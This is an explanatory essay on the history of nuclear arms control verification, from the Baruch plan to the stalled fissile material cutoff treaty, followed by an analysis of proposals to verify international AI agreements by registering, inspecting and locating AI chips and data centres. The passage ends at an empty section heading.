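On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American plan for international control to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. It kept the central idea of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, that an international authority should control the dangerous plants. Baruch's main change concerned enforcement, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history published by the US Department of Energy. The earlier report had deliberately avoided the subject so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which members of the Security Council would not be able to veto.

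Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban atomic weapons. The Soviet Union wanted to abolish the weapons before setting up the control authority, while the United States offered to give up its bombs in stages as the control system took effect. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the Soviet objection that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to pressure other countries.

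Each side's timetable put the other at risk. The American timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and plants while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have had to give up those bombs under the Soviet timetable before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. Delegates went on debating what inspectors could visit and measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

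An IAEA history calls the commission's failure a "tragedy of mutual distrust". Inspection was part of the dispute because Stalin's government was unlikely to let foreigners run its mines and plants. But better instruments would not have settled who should disarm first or who could punish a violation.

### The Soviet statement of 1955

In 1946 only the United States had made significant amounts of fissile material. By 1955 the Soviet Union and Britain had also been producing it for years, and nobody outside each government knew how much that government had. That May, American, Soviet, British, French and Canadian delegates were meeting privately in a UN subcommittee to discuss cutting armies and abolishing nuclear weapons in stages.

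On 10 May the Soviet delegation accepted several Western positions, including those on the size of armies and the timing of nuclear disarmament. It also admitted that "there are possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for secretly making nuclear weapons. In *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (1965), Clemens and Griffiths write that this admission effectively ended Soviet demands for a ban without inspection, because Moscow now accepted that a state could hide a stockpile. The delegation warned in its proposal that inspections agreed while states distrusted each other would create a false sense of security.

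The Soviet proposal called for complete nuclear disarmament while conceding that inspectors might be unable to verify it. Western delegates welcomed the proposal, although the French delegate, Jules Moch, thought it looked "too good to be true". In September the American delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on all his government's earlier disarmament positions. He and the other Western delegates called for more research into the problems of control that the Soviets had raised.

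Both sides then gave more attention to narrower measures covering explosions, troop movements and airfields, which are all much easier to observe than stored fissile material. The Soviet proposal already included a ban on nuclear tests, as well as observation posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of a surprise attack. At a summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower suggested that the two countries let each other photograph their territory from the air.

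A cutoff of future production would also have avoided the need to find old stocks. Mian and von Hippel write in *Policy and Technical Issues Facing a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* that the United States first proposed one in the mid-1950s, and the Soviet Union refused. The United States had larger stocks at the time, and it supported a 1957 UN resolution on the subject partly to lock in that lead. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union proposed a cutoff and the United States refused.

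The United States had already stopped making HEU for weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* dates the end of that production to 1964, although the country went on making plutonium for weapons until the late 1980s. It could end HEU production without a treaty because it already had enough.

### Why the arms treaties counted missiles and launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit their arms race without giving either side the means to destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack. As Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a warhead in storage could not take part in such an attack. The two governments therefore concentrated on the missiles, submarines and bombers that could deliver warheads, and dealt with the warheads themselves indirectly through counting rules.

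This also suited their means of verification. In the early treaties they relied on "national technical means", their own satellites and other remote sensors. A satellite can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but not the 4 kg of plutonium in a typical warhead, which takes up about 200 cubic centimetres, less than a coffee mug holds.

| Treaty | Signed | Main limits | How each side checked |
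|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | No new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and a cap on submarine launchers | National technical means |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | National technical means |
| INF | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means and inspections |
| START I | 1991 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, and 6,000 warheads assigned to them | National technical means, inspections and monitoring at missile factories |
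| New START | 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads | National technical means, data exchanges and inspections |

SALT II never legally took effect, though both governments said they would observe its limits. Later treaties had much more intrusive verification. Under START I, each side reported its missiles and tracked them from the factory to destruction or conversion. New START let inspectors choose a deployed missile and count the objects on its front end, which the inspected country could cover to hide their shape.

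None of these treaties required either side to destroy warheads or give up fissile material. A government could take a warhead off a missile, store it and use it again after the treaty ended. SIPRI counted 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026, of which 4,012 were deployed, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens*. A treaty that counted only deployed warheads would therefore exclude most of the world's warheads.

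In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a way to inspect plutonium from warheads without revealing its shape. A detector measured the neutrons and gamma rays coming from a closed container, and a computer then showed inspectors only whether the container held more than an agreed amount of weapon-grade plutonium, such as 2 kg. No treaty has used the method. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the project's end to fading political interest and unresolved technical questions, including how inspectors could be sure the equipment was genuine.

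### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 could rely on material accounting because most of its members without nuclear weapons had little or no weapon-usable material. Errors in reconstructing past production, which run to tonnes for the United States, were therefore a minor problem in most of these states. Their plants were also civil, so inspectors mostly had to protect commercial secrets instead of warhead designs.

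In return for safeguards, these states received three things. Other members without nuclear weapons, including rival neighbours, accepted the same inspections. The treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and provided for cooperation in developing it. The nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The treaty did not require the nuclear-armed members to accept safeguards, even on civil plants. All five have voluntarily offered some plants for inspection, but the IAEA inspects only a few because it has little money and treats them as a low priority. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* describes complaints that this arrangement puts other members' civil nuclear industries at a competitive disadvantage.

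In 1995 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent. As part of the agreement, the nuclear-armed members supported an immediate start to negotiations on a cutoff treaty. Members repeated the commitment at conferences in 2000 and 2010. Those without nuclear weapons can therefore point to a specific promise that the nuclear-armed states haven't kept, although most of the obstruction has recently come from Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

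### American and Russian agreements on weapons material

The largest transfer of fissile material out of weapons use was a commercial sale. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium to make reactor fuel, which it sold to the United States. Mian and von Hippel note that this was equivalent to 20,000 warheads, at 25 kg per warhead. The last shipment left in November 2013, so the programme removed on average about 1,000 warheads' worth a year.

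American monitors visited the Russian plants and watched as metal that Russia described as shredded weapon components entered the process. Instruments measured the uranium as workers diluted it. The monitors could not establish how much HEU Russia was keeping, but the United States did not need to know that to carry out the deal, because it could measure the fuel it was buying. Russia needed the money and American power companies needed the fuel, so both countries had reasons besides disarmament to continue.

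In 1997 the United States and Russia agreed on controls for reactors that had made plutonium for weapons. They promised not to restart the ones they had already closed. Russia was still running three, which it could not easily shut because they supplied heat and electricity to Siberian cities. It promised not to use the new plutonium from these reactors in weapons and agreed to let American monitors check the stored material.

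According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, Russia shut two of the reactors, at Seversk, in April and June 2008. Those two had made about 10 tonnes of plutonium since 1994. The third reactor closed in 2010. About 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium remain subject to the agreement, which was apparently still in force at the start of 2025. The panel thinks it unlikely that the United States still carries out inspections.

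An agreement to dispose of existing plutonium was less successful. In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to eliminate 34 tonnes, enough for 8,500 warheads at 4 kg each, mainly by turning it into reactor fuel. They also agreed to let the IAEA verify the work. The American fuel plant ran years late and far over budget, and the United States decided to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that the United States could recover the plutonium and reuse it in weapons.

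Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, as relations worsened, and formally ended its participation in October 2025. By then the United States had cancelled its own dilution programme. Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026) cites a May 2026 *New York Times* report that the Trump administration planned to offer companies plutonium from dismantled warheads as reactor fuel.

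The two countries disagreed about the cost and method of disposal, among other things, but neither based its case on a claim that the other had hidden plutonium, so better verification would have done little to save the agreement. The uranium sale had a further advantage because diluted HEU is ordinary reactor fuel, which costs less than fuel made from plutonium.

### North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015

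The Agreed Framework of October 1994 followed the dispute over North Korea's plutonium declaration. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to confirm the freeze. The United States promised to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, and of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

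Workers sealed about 8,000 used fuel rods in canisters, and for eight years North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon. Inspectors could check the freeze fairly easily because they knew where the plants were and could see whether they were operating. But they had no comparable way to look for centrifuges elsewhere in the country.

In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme, and the fuel oil shipments soon stopped. The promised reactors were years behind schedule. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and separated the plutonium in the stored rods. It tested a bomb in 2006. The freeze had delayed the plutonium programme for most of a decade, but the agreement left North Korea with the spent fuel and the plant to reprocess it.

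The 2015 agreement with Iran covered both routes to a bomb and set limits in numbers.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg as hexafluoride gas, containing about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 early machines | 10 years |
| Uranium enrichment at Fordow | None | 15 years |
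| Reprocessing | None | 15 years |

Iran also agreed to rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak so that it would make much less plutonium, and to send the reactor's used fuel abroad.

The American government wanted to keep Iran about a year away from having enough HEU for a bomb. At roughly one separative work unit (SWU) per machine a year, 5,060 centrifuges would take about 50 weeks to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium. Using the permitted stock of enriched uranium first would reduce this to about 40 weeks. Both figures assume ideal efficiency and leave out the time needed to reconfigure the plant, so a year was a reasonable estimate. If Iran used its declared plant, these limits on centrifuges and uranium stock gave inspectors time to detect a violation and governments time to respond.

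Critics objected that the most important limits would expire within 10 to 15 years, after which Iran could lawfully build a much larger enrichment industry. Supporters replied that temporary limits were better than none, and that inspectors would keep some of their extra access for longer. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the enrichment limits.

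Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019 and enriched uranium to 60% from April 2021. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the UN sanctions that the agreement had lifted. The sanctions came back into force in late September, and Iran declared the agreement over on 18 October. In June 2026 American and Iranian negotiators were concentrating on four nuclear issues, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 6/11/26* (2026). No new agreement had replaced the old one by late that year.

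### The stalled cutoff treaty

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called by consensus for a verifiable treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, agreed in March 1995 on a mandate for the talks. The Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon had drafted the mandate to postpone the main disagreement, which was whether the treaty should cover existing stocks. It mentioned only production but allowed any delegation to raise the subject of stocks.

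The conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A committee on the treaty met briefly in 1998 but made no progress. For years afterwards, China and others wanted parallel talks on subjects such as weapons in space, while the United States wanted to negotiate only a cutoff. In May 2009 members agreed on a programme of work. Mian recounts that Pakistan then prevented them from carrying it out, and did so again in January 2010.

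Pakistan argues that a ban on new production would make India's lead permanent. It points to plutonium that India has separated for breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. India had about 5 tonnes of it when Mian and von Hippel described the dispute and now has about 10. The International Panel on Fissile Materials does not count this plutonium as directly available for weapons, because India uses it to fuel its first breeder reactor. But that reactor could produce weapon-grade plutonium in the uranium around its core. Pakistan's objection therefore has a technical basis, although blocking the talks also lets Pakistan keep producing fissile material.

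The panel tried to find a compromise on existing stocks in its draft treaty. States could keep the material in their weapons programmes, but could not make weapons from civil plutonium, military surpluses or naval fuel. Whenever they reduced their arsenals, they would have to declare the recovered material surplus. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have opposed including existing stocks, arguing that this would make a treaty impossible to negotiate.

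Submarine fuel would also make a cutoff harder to verify. The United States, Britain, Russia and India use HEU in naval reactors, and most proposals would let them continue. The United States has set aside 152 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium for this purpose, enough for about 6,000 weapons at 25 kg each. Inspectors would have to confirm that uranium leaving such a reserve went into a submarine, without learning the secret design of the fuel.

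Meerburg and von Hippel described a partial solution to the problem of verifying that highly enriched uranium withdrawn for naval fuel is not diverted to weapons. Inspectors would measure the uranium leaving the store and compare the amount with published estimates of what a submarine reactor holds. They would then fire neutrons into a sealed container of finished fuel and look for the bursts of neutrons from a chain reaction, which would indicate how much uranium-235 was inside. They would still have to confirm that the fuel went into a reactor. France avoids the problem by using low-enriched uranium in its naval reactors.

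In 2006, the United States submitted a draft treaty that included no international verification. The Bush administration argued that even costly and intrusive inspections would not provide "high confidence" that states were complying. The International Panel on Fissile Materials disagreed, concluding that inspections were feasible and could cost less than the IAEA's existing safeguards budget.

The panel expected inspectors to solve problems like those posed by old enrichment plants. Three of Russia's four plants made HEU until about 1988, so swipe samples there might pick up particles from lawful past production. Meerburg and von Hippel report that the physicist Alexander Glaser thought laboratories could distinguish new particles by their age.

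The Bush administration had better grounds for doubt about secret centrifuge plants, which inspectors might well miss. A secret plant making enough material for one bomb a year would hardly change the position of Russia or the United States, though it could be important in a state with a small arsenal. A cutoff would therefore be easiest to verify adequately in countries with large arsenals, where it would make the least difference.

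### What a cutoff would leave in place

At the beginning of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the June 2026 update by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. The world has about 12,000 warheads, but this plutonium would be enough for about 35,000 at 4 kg each, and this HEU for about 44,000 at 25 kg each.

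The table compares the five largest military plutonium stocks with the number of warheads in each country's military stockpile. The plutonium figures include material already in warheads.

| State | Plutonium in or available for weapons | Warheads possible at 4 kg each | Warheads in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 88 tonnes | 22,000 | more than 4,000 |
| United States | 38.4 tonnes | 9,600 | about 3,700 |
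| France | 6 tonnes | 1,500 | 290 |
| Britain | 3.2 tonnes | 800 | 225 |
| China | 3 tonnes | 750 | 620 |

France shows how little a cutoff might restrict such a state. It stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1992 and HEU in 1996, but it has kept the material from warheads it dismantled after the Cold War and says it will use it in new weapons as necessary. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal, according to Cebu Daily News. France could carry out that order without producing more fissile material.

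China has much less to spare. An arsenal of 1,000 warheads would need about 4 tonnes of plutonium at 4 kg each, a tonne more than its estimated military stock. The actual amount needed depends on secret warhead designs, but a production cutoff could start to limit China's arsenal within a few years. China has never formally renounced production for weapons, and it has published no figures for its civil plutonium since declaring 40.9 kg for 2016.

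India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea each have less than a tonne of plutonium available for weapons. India and Pakistan are still producing material for weapons, Israel probably is too, and North Korea is able to. A production cutoff would constrain these countries much more than Russia or the United States, which helps to explain why the larger powers have supported one and Pakistan has blocked it.

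To constrain the largest arsenals, a treaty would have to reduce stocks as well. Mian and von Hippel calculated that 5,000 warheads would require 20 tonnes of plutonium and 125 tonnes of HEU. By that measure, Russia could give up more than three-quarters of its military plutonium and still have enough for a larger arsenal than it has today. But inspectors would then have to verify what Russia kept, the problem Soviet negotiators raised in 1955.

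### Agreements in late 2026

The United States and Russia have had no treaty limit on the size of their nuclear arsenals since New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and its members held their latest review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The two previous conferences, in 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed final document. Negotiations on the cutoff treaty that members first endorsed in 1995 had still not begun.

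In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), Wan, Tefera and colleagues compared 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021. They found that governments reached 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that such agreements need mutual trust at a time when each side feels vulnerable to the other.

Satellites and laboratory methods kept improving, so technology cannot explain the decline after 2000. Mutual trust is a less convincing explanation for the earlier successes, because Washington and Moscow deeply distrusted each other when they signed SALT I and the INF treaty, which is why they needed verification. They also shared an interest in limiting an expensive and dangerous arms race. Part of the decline may reflect how much the treaties of the 1990s already covered.

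Political decisions ended the Iran agreement while verification was still working, and the plutonium disposal programme when verification had barely begun. Verification problems mattered more in 1955, when nobody had a reliable way to find hidden stocks, and in North Korea, where inspectors could confirm a freeze at Yongbyon but could not search for centrifuges elsewhere. Stronger political support might have given inspectors wider access in North Korea, but it would not have given negotiators in 1955 a way to find hidden bombs.

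Technical work on disarmament continues even without negotiations. A UN expert group on verifying disarmament should start work in 2027, according to Mayhew and colleagues.

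## Proposals to count and locate AI chips as nuclear material is counted

Since 2023 several research groups have proposed that governments verify agreements on artificial intelligence by keeping track of AI chips, much as the IAEA keeps track of uranium and plutonium. Companies train the most capable AI systems by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. If inspectors knew where the chips were, they would know where large training runs could take place. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each one is a separate object that can carry its own serial number. The main difficulties are tracing the millions of chips that companies sold before anyone kept a register and finding hidden sites too small to stand out. No government is publicly known to have adopted such a scheme.

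### What the proposals borrow from nuclear control

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was the first detailed version of the idea. The same chips can train a harmless AI system or a dangerous one, just as the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium. Shavit therefore wanted inspectors to learn both where the chips were and what they had been used for. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, and the chip's owner would have to explain that record. In the same year, Baker described how inspectors could verify a count of the chips using methods from nuclear arms control.

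| Nuclear control | AI counterpart | Weak point in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant | Chip factory | The product goes to many private buyers |
| Accounts of nuclear material | Register of chips and their owners | Chips already in use were never on one |
| Reactor | Data centre | Many kinds of building can house chips |
| Reactor heat and krypton-85 | Electricity use and waste heat | Ordinary computing gives off the same heat |
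| Swipe samples | None | Computing leaves no dust to collect |

Chips have no counterpart to the swipe sampling in the last row, which matters because swipe samples exposed North Korea's false plutonium declaration and Iran's enrichment at Kalaye Electric. An owner who removed chips from a building before inspectors arrived would leave no such traces. But Baker thinks the comparison favours chips in another respect, because far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can mine or process uranium.

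### Following a batch of chips

Baker's hypothetical agreement would require states to report the location and number of every advanced AI chip and of the machines that make them. Chips built for data centres would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them. Baker presents the scheme as a demonstration of what known methods could do and does not recommend it as policy.

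Verification would start in the factory. Instruments on the production machines would record output, and inspectors would compare it with the factory's purchases of materials. Monitors at the gates would check what left. Inspectors would also search the factory for undeclared machines and compare its layout with the declared plans to check for a hidden production line.

Factories print many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and other plants cut up the wafer and package the chips. Shavit proposed tracking the wafers between these plants. If a shipment disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Each finished chip would have a permanent number, and a directory would link that number to the chip's owner. The owner would have to report if the chip was resold or broke.

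The buyer would then declare which data centre held the chips. Cameras and satellite positioning could track the chips on the way there. At the data centre, inspectors would choose numbers at random from the register and ask the operator to show them those chips. They would read the number on each chip and look for signs of tampering. An operator that didn't want inspectors inside could send the servers holding the chosen chips to a neutral site, after removing the data storage.

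Suppose the register lists N chips at a site and M of them are missing. To have a probability p of picking at least one missing chip, inspectors need to ask for about

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N).

If a company with 100,000 chips had secretly sold 1,000, inspectors would need to ask to see 229 chips to have a 90% chance of discovering it. If it had sold only 100, they would need to ask to see about 2,300. At a large reprocessing plant, measurement error can hide a 1% loss of plutonium, but a chip is either there or not, so inspectors can improve their chances by checking more of them.

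An operator might claim that it had just shipped out the chips on the inspectors' list. To address this, Baker proposes a minimum holding period, so that a chip could not leave soon after it arrived. To find unregistered chips on site, inspectors would also count the chips in the server rooms, check rooms that supposedly held none, and watch the exits in case staff moved chips to avoid the count.

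Inspectors would watch workers destroy worn-out chips, or the owner could store the chips until they were obsolete. Waiting isn't an option for plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

These measures would not reveal an undeclared data centre. To find one, Baker relies on evidence from satellite images, purchases of data-centre equipment and insiders, and on challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspicious site. He counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and tentatively calls the system highly reliable. That is optimistic about finding undeclared sites, because small centrifuge plants have been hard to find with satellites and inspections on request. One well-kept secret could also defeat several layers at once.

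### What inspections would cost

Baker made three rough comparisons with the IAEA's work in 2019 and 2020.

| Measure | IAEA safeguards | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year, or sites to inspect | 2,900 inspections | 100 to 1,000 large data centres, fewer with advanced AI chips |
| Items examined a year | about 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 |
| World economic output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% |

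He concluded that the direct cost of inspections would be lower than the IAEA's, or at most ten times as high. He deliberately overstated the cost in some of his assumptions. He assumed that the world had 2.5 billion AI chips and that examining one would put 100 out of use for a day. For the last row, he assumed that AI chips produce all of the world's output.

But he also assumed that a serious violation would take at least 10,000 chips running for a year, an assumption that makes cheating easier to catch. The estimate leaves out the cost of developing secure chips. If inspectors had to stop production at chip factories to check output, the cost could be much higher.

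Shavit estimated how many inspectors would be needed to detect a training run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a very large run in 2023. He assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022. Completing the run in a month would take about 1,270 of those chips. To have a 90% chance of detecting it within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had active in 2021.

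The number of inspectors needed rises steeply for smaller runs. By the same method, catching a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 2,300 inspectors, because the run would occupy a tenth as many chips. The estimate also assumes that the register is complete, because inspectors cannot randomly select a chip they don't know exists.

### Later schemes, and what has been built

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorted ten methods by the cooperation they need. Governments could use five on their own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require letting inspectors into data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The last two need specially designed chips that report their location or any forbidden use.

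They also list ways a state could evade the methods that governments can use alone. It could make its own chips or use old ones, buy through shell companies, put a data centre underground or inside a power station, or release the data centre's heat into a large body of water. They expect the methods to cover one another's gaps when combined, but do not estimate how often the combination would succeed.

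Baker returned to the subject with several co-authors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task much as nuclear inspectors do. Owners of large numbers of chips would declare what they have and how they use it, and inspectors would check that the declarations were correct and complete. They describe six largely separate ways of checking:

- security features inside the chips
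- devices that sample the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The technical methods for finding hidden chips rely mainly on tracking each chip from the factory to its destruction. Another option is to build chips or servers that stop working unless they regularly receive permission. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement, since a determined state could put a data centre underwater or disguise it as another kind of building. They reason that a cheating state will choose the route inspectors watch least well, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres is of little use if hidden ones are easy to build.

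Few of the parts these proposals need exist. Nvidia and other companies sell chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, meant to let two parties run an agreed program on private data without seeing each other's contribution. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to see whether two organisations could run safety tests on a model without exposing it. The pilot did not involve finding or counting chips. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the feature. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

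In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location partly from how long signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The software would help an honest owner find stolen chips, but customers could choose whether to install it, so a smuggler would leave it off.

The most demanding scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose researchers think that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered models such as R1,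 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

Under the draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored sites. The drafters think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but admit that governments lack the political will.

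The exemption for 16 chips would let an owner exceed the lower limit of 10²² operations for unapproved training without holding an illegal number of chips. Shavit puts an H100's speed at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would pass that limit in about a week. They would take two years to reach 10²⁴.

Other researchers have compared whole systems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a long Oxford study, covers five families of possible agreements, according to its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, two of whose staff contributed, explains in a piece with the same title that the study makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that its conclusions will be more robust. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines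 the IAEA's methods one by one as possible models for AI. These studies examine what could work, but nobody is publicly known to have tested a full system on a working fleet of chips.

### How few factories make the chips

The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than that of enriched uranium. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. According to figures that Shavit cites, fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 could make chips at the 14-nanometre level of detail or finer, which Shavit took as the level needed for efficient AI training.

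A secret factory for advanced chips would be hard to hide, more like a gaseous diffusion plant than a centrifuge workshop. It would cost billions of dollars, and the few suppliers of its machines would notice the orders. But as with centrifuges, a state denied imports has a reason to make its own. Export controls keep the Chinese manufacturer SMIC from buying ASML's best lithography machines, so it uses older ones to make AI chips for the technology company Huawei. These chips lag behind Nvidia's, but an agreement that included China could not rely on ASML and TSMC alone and would need inspectors in Chinese factories.

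Diversion from a declared factory may be a bigger risk. A standard wafer holds roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, so 10,000 chips would take two or three hundred wafers after allowing for defects. A large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. Factories already track each wafer, so inspectors would have good records to check, but they would need to catch small discrepancies.

They would also need to know who the customers really were. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made it for another company. An accurate count of wafers would not have revealed this, because the chips left the factory in an ordinary sale.

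### Smuggled and untracked chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many there. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

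The range is wide because nobody keeps the register that would narrow it. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Smuggled chips numbering 140,000 would equal 7% to 9% of those shipments, though they included other models. That many chips would also be enough for 14 violations of the size Baker assumed in his cost estimate.

Smuggling makes a register of chips useful, but it also limits how far one can be relied on. Manufacturers and distributors knew who first bought their chips but had little means of checking where the chips went afterwards. Random checks of serial numbers would address this problem if the buyers' countries admitted inspectors. But inspectors who found chips missing from one country would still have to find them in another, which might not have accepted inspections.

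Chips sold before a register exists pose a similar problem. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to locate them. About half a million H100s shipped in 2023, and adding the estimate for 2024 brings the total to 2 to 2.5 million. If an initial survey missed 2% of those, 40,000 to 50,000 chips would be missing from the register.

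Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police search for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data and whistleblowers. This would resemble reconstructing past plutonium production, but would be easier in some ways. Manufacturers' sales records are recent, and buyers' accounts show the large sums they paid. Old chips also become less useful as faster ones replace them, so a hidden stock matters less each year, whereas hidden plutonium remains useful to a bomb-maker for generations.

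### Finding data centres by their power and heat

The biggest AI data centres are very hard to hide. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the largest operating one, Colossus 2 in the United States, at about 946 megawatts, about as much as the Soviet diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk used. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so the site needs large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

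A far smaller site can still matter, depending on the rule it breaks. An H100 server draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, not counting the power for cooling the building. The table assumes each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second without stopping, but real training runs are often slower.

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Nuclear activity with similar power or heat |
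|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 kW | 2 years | Centrifuge plant, one bomb a year (27 kW) |
| 100 | 130 kW | 4 months | |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 12 days | Gaseous diffusion, one bomb a year (1.3 MW) |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 28 hours | Small plutonium reactor (25 MW) |

Remote sensing would therefore do little to enforce MIRI's limit. A site with 100 chips could exceed it within months while using no more power than many commercial buildings. Baker and colleagues consider rules for training that uses thousands of chips for several months. A site used for such training would draw several megawatts, about as much as a small conventional data centre. Analysts might see the site in an image, but they would need other evidence to distinguish it from the many lawful buildings that use as much power.

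Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's computing from its electricity use, as the CIA did for enrichment. They warn that such measurements may reveal only large violations. The estimate also requires knowing how efficient the chips are, just as the CIA had to know the efficiency of enrichment plants, which was the weak point of its estimates. Newer chips do more computing per kilowatt, so a site of a given capability uses less electricity and becomes harder to find over time.

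Staff may be a better source of evidence than heat. Public papers list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and the lists probably leave out many people who built or maintained the data centres. Any of them could report a violation. But a government running a secret project could choose a smaller, more loyal team, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people such work needs.

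### Private owners and commercial secrets

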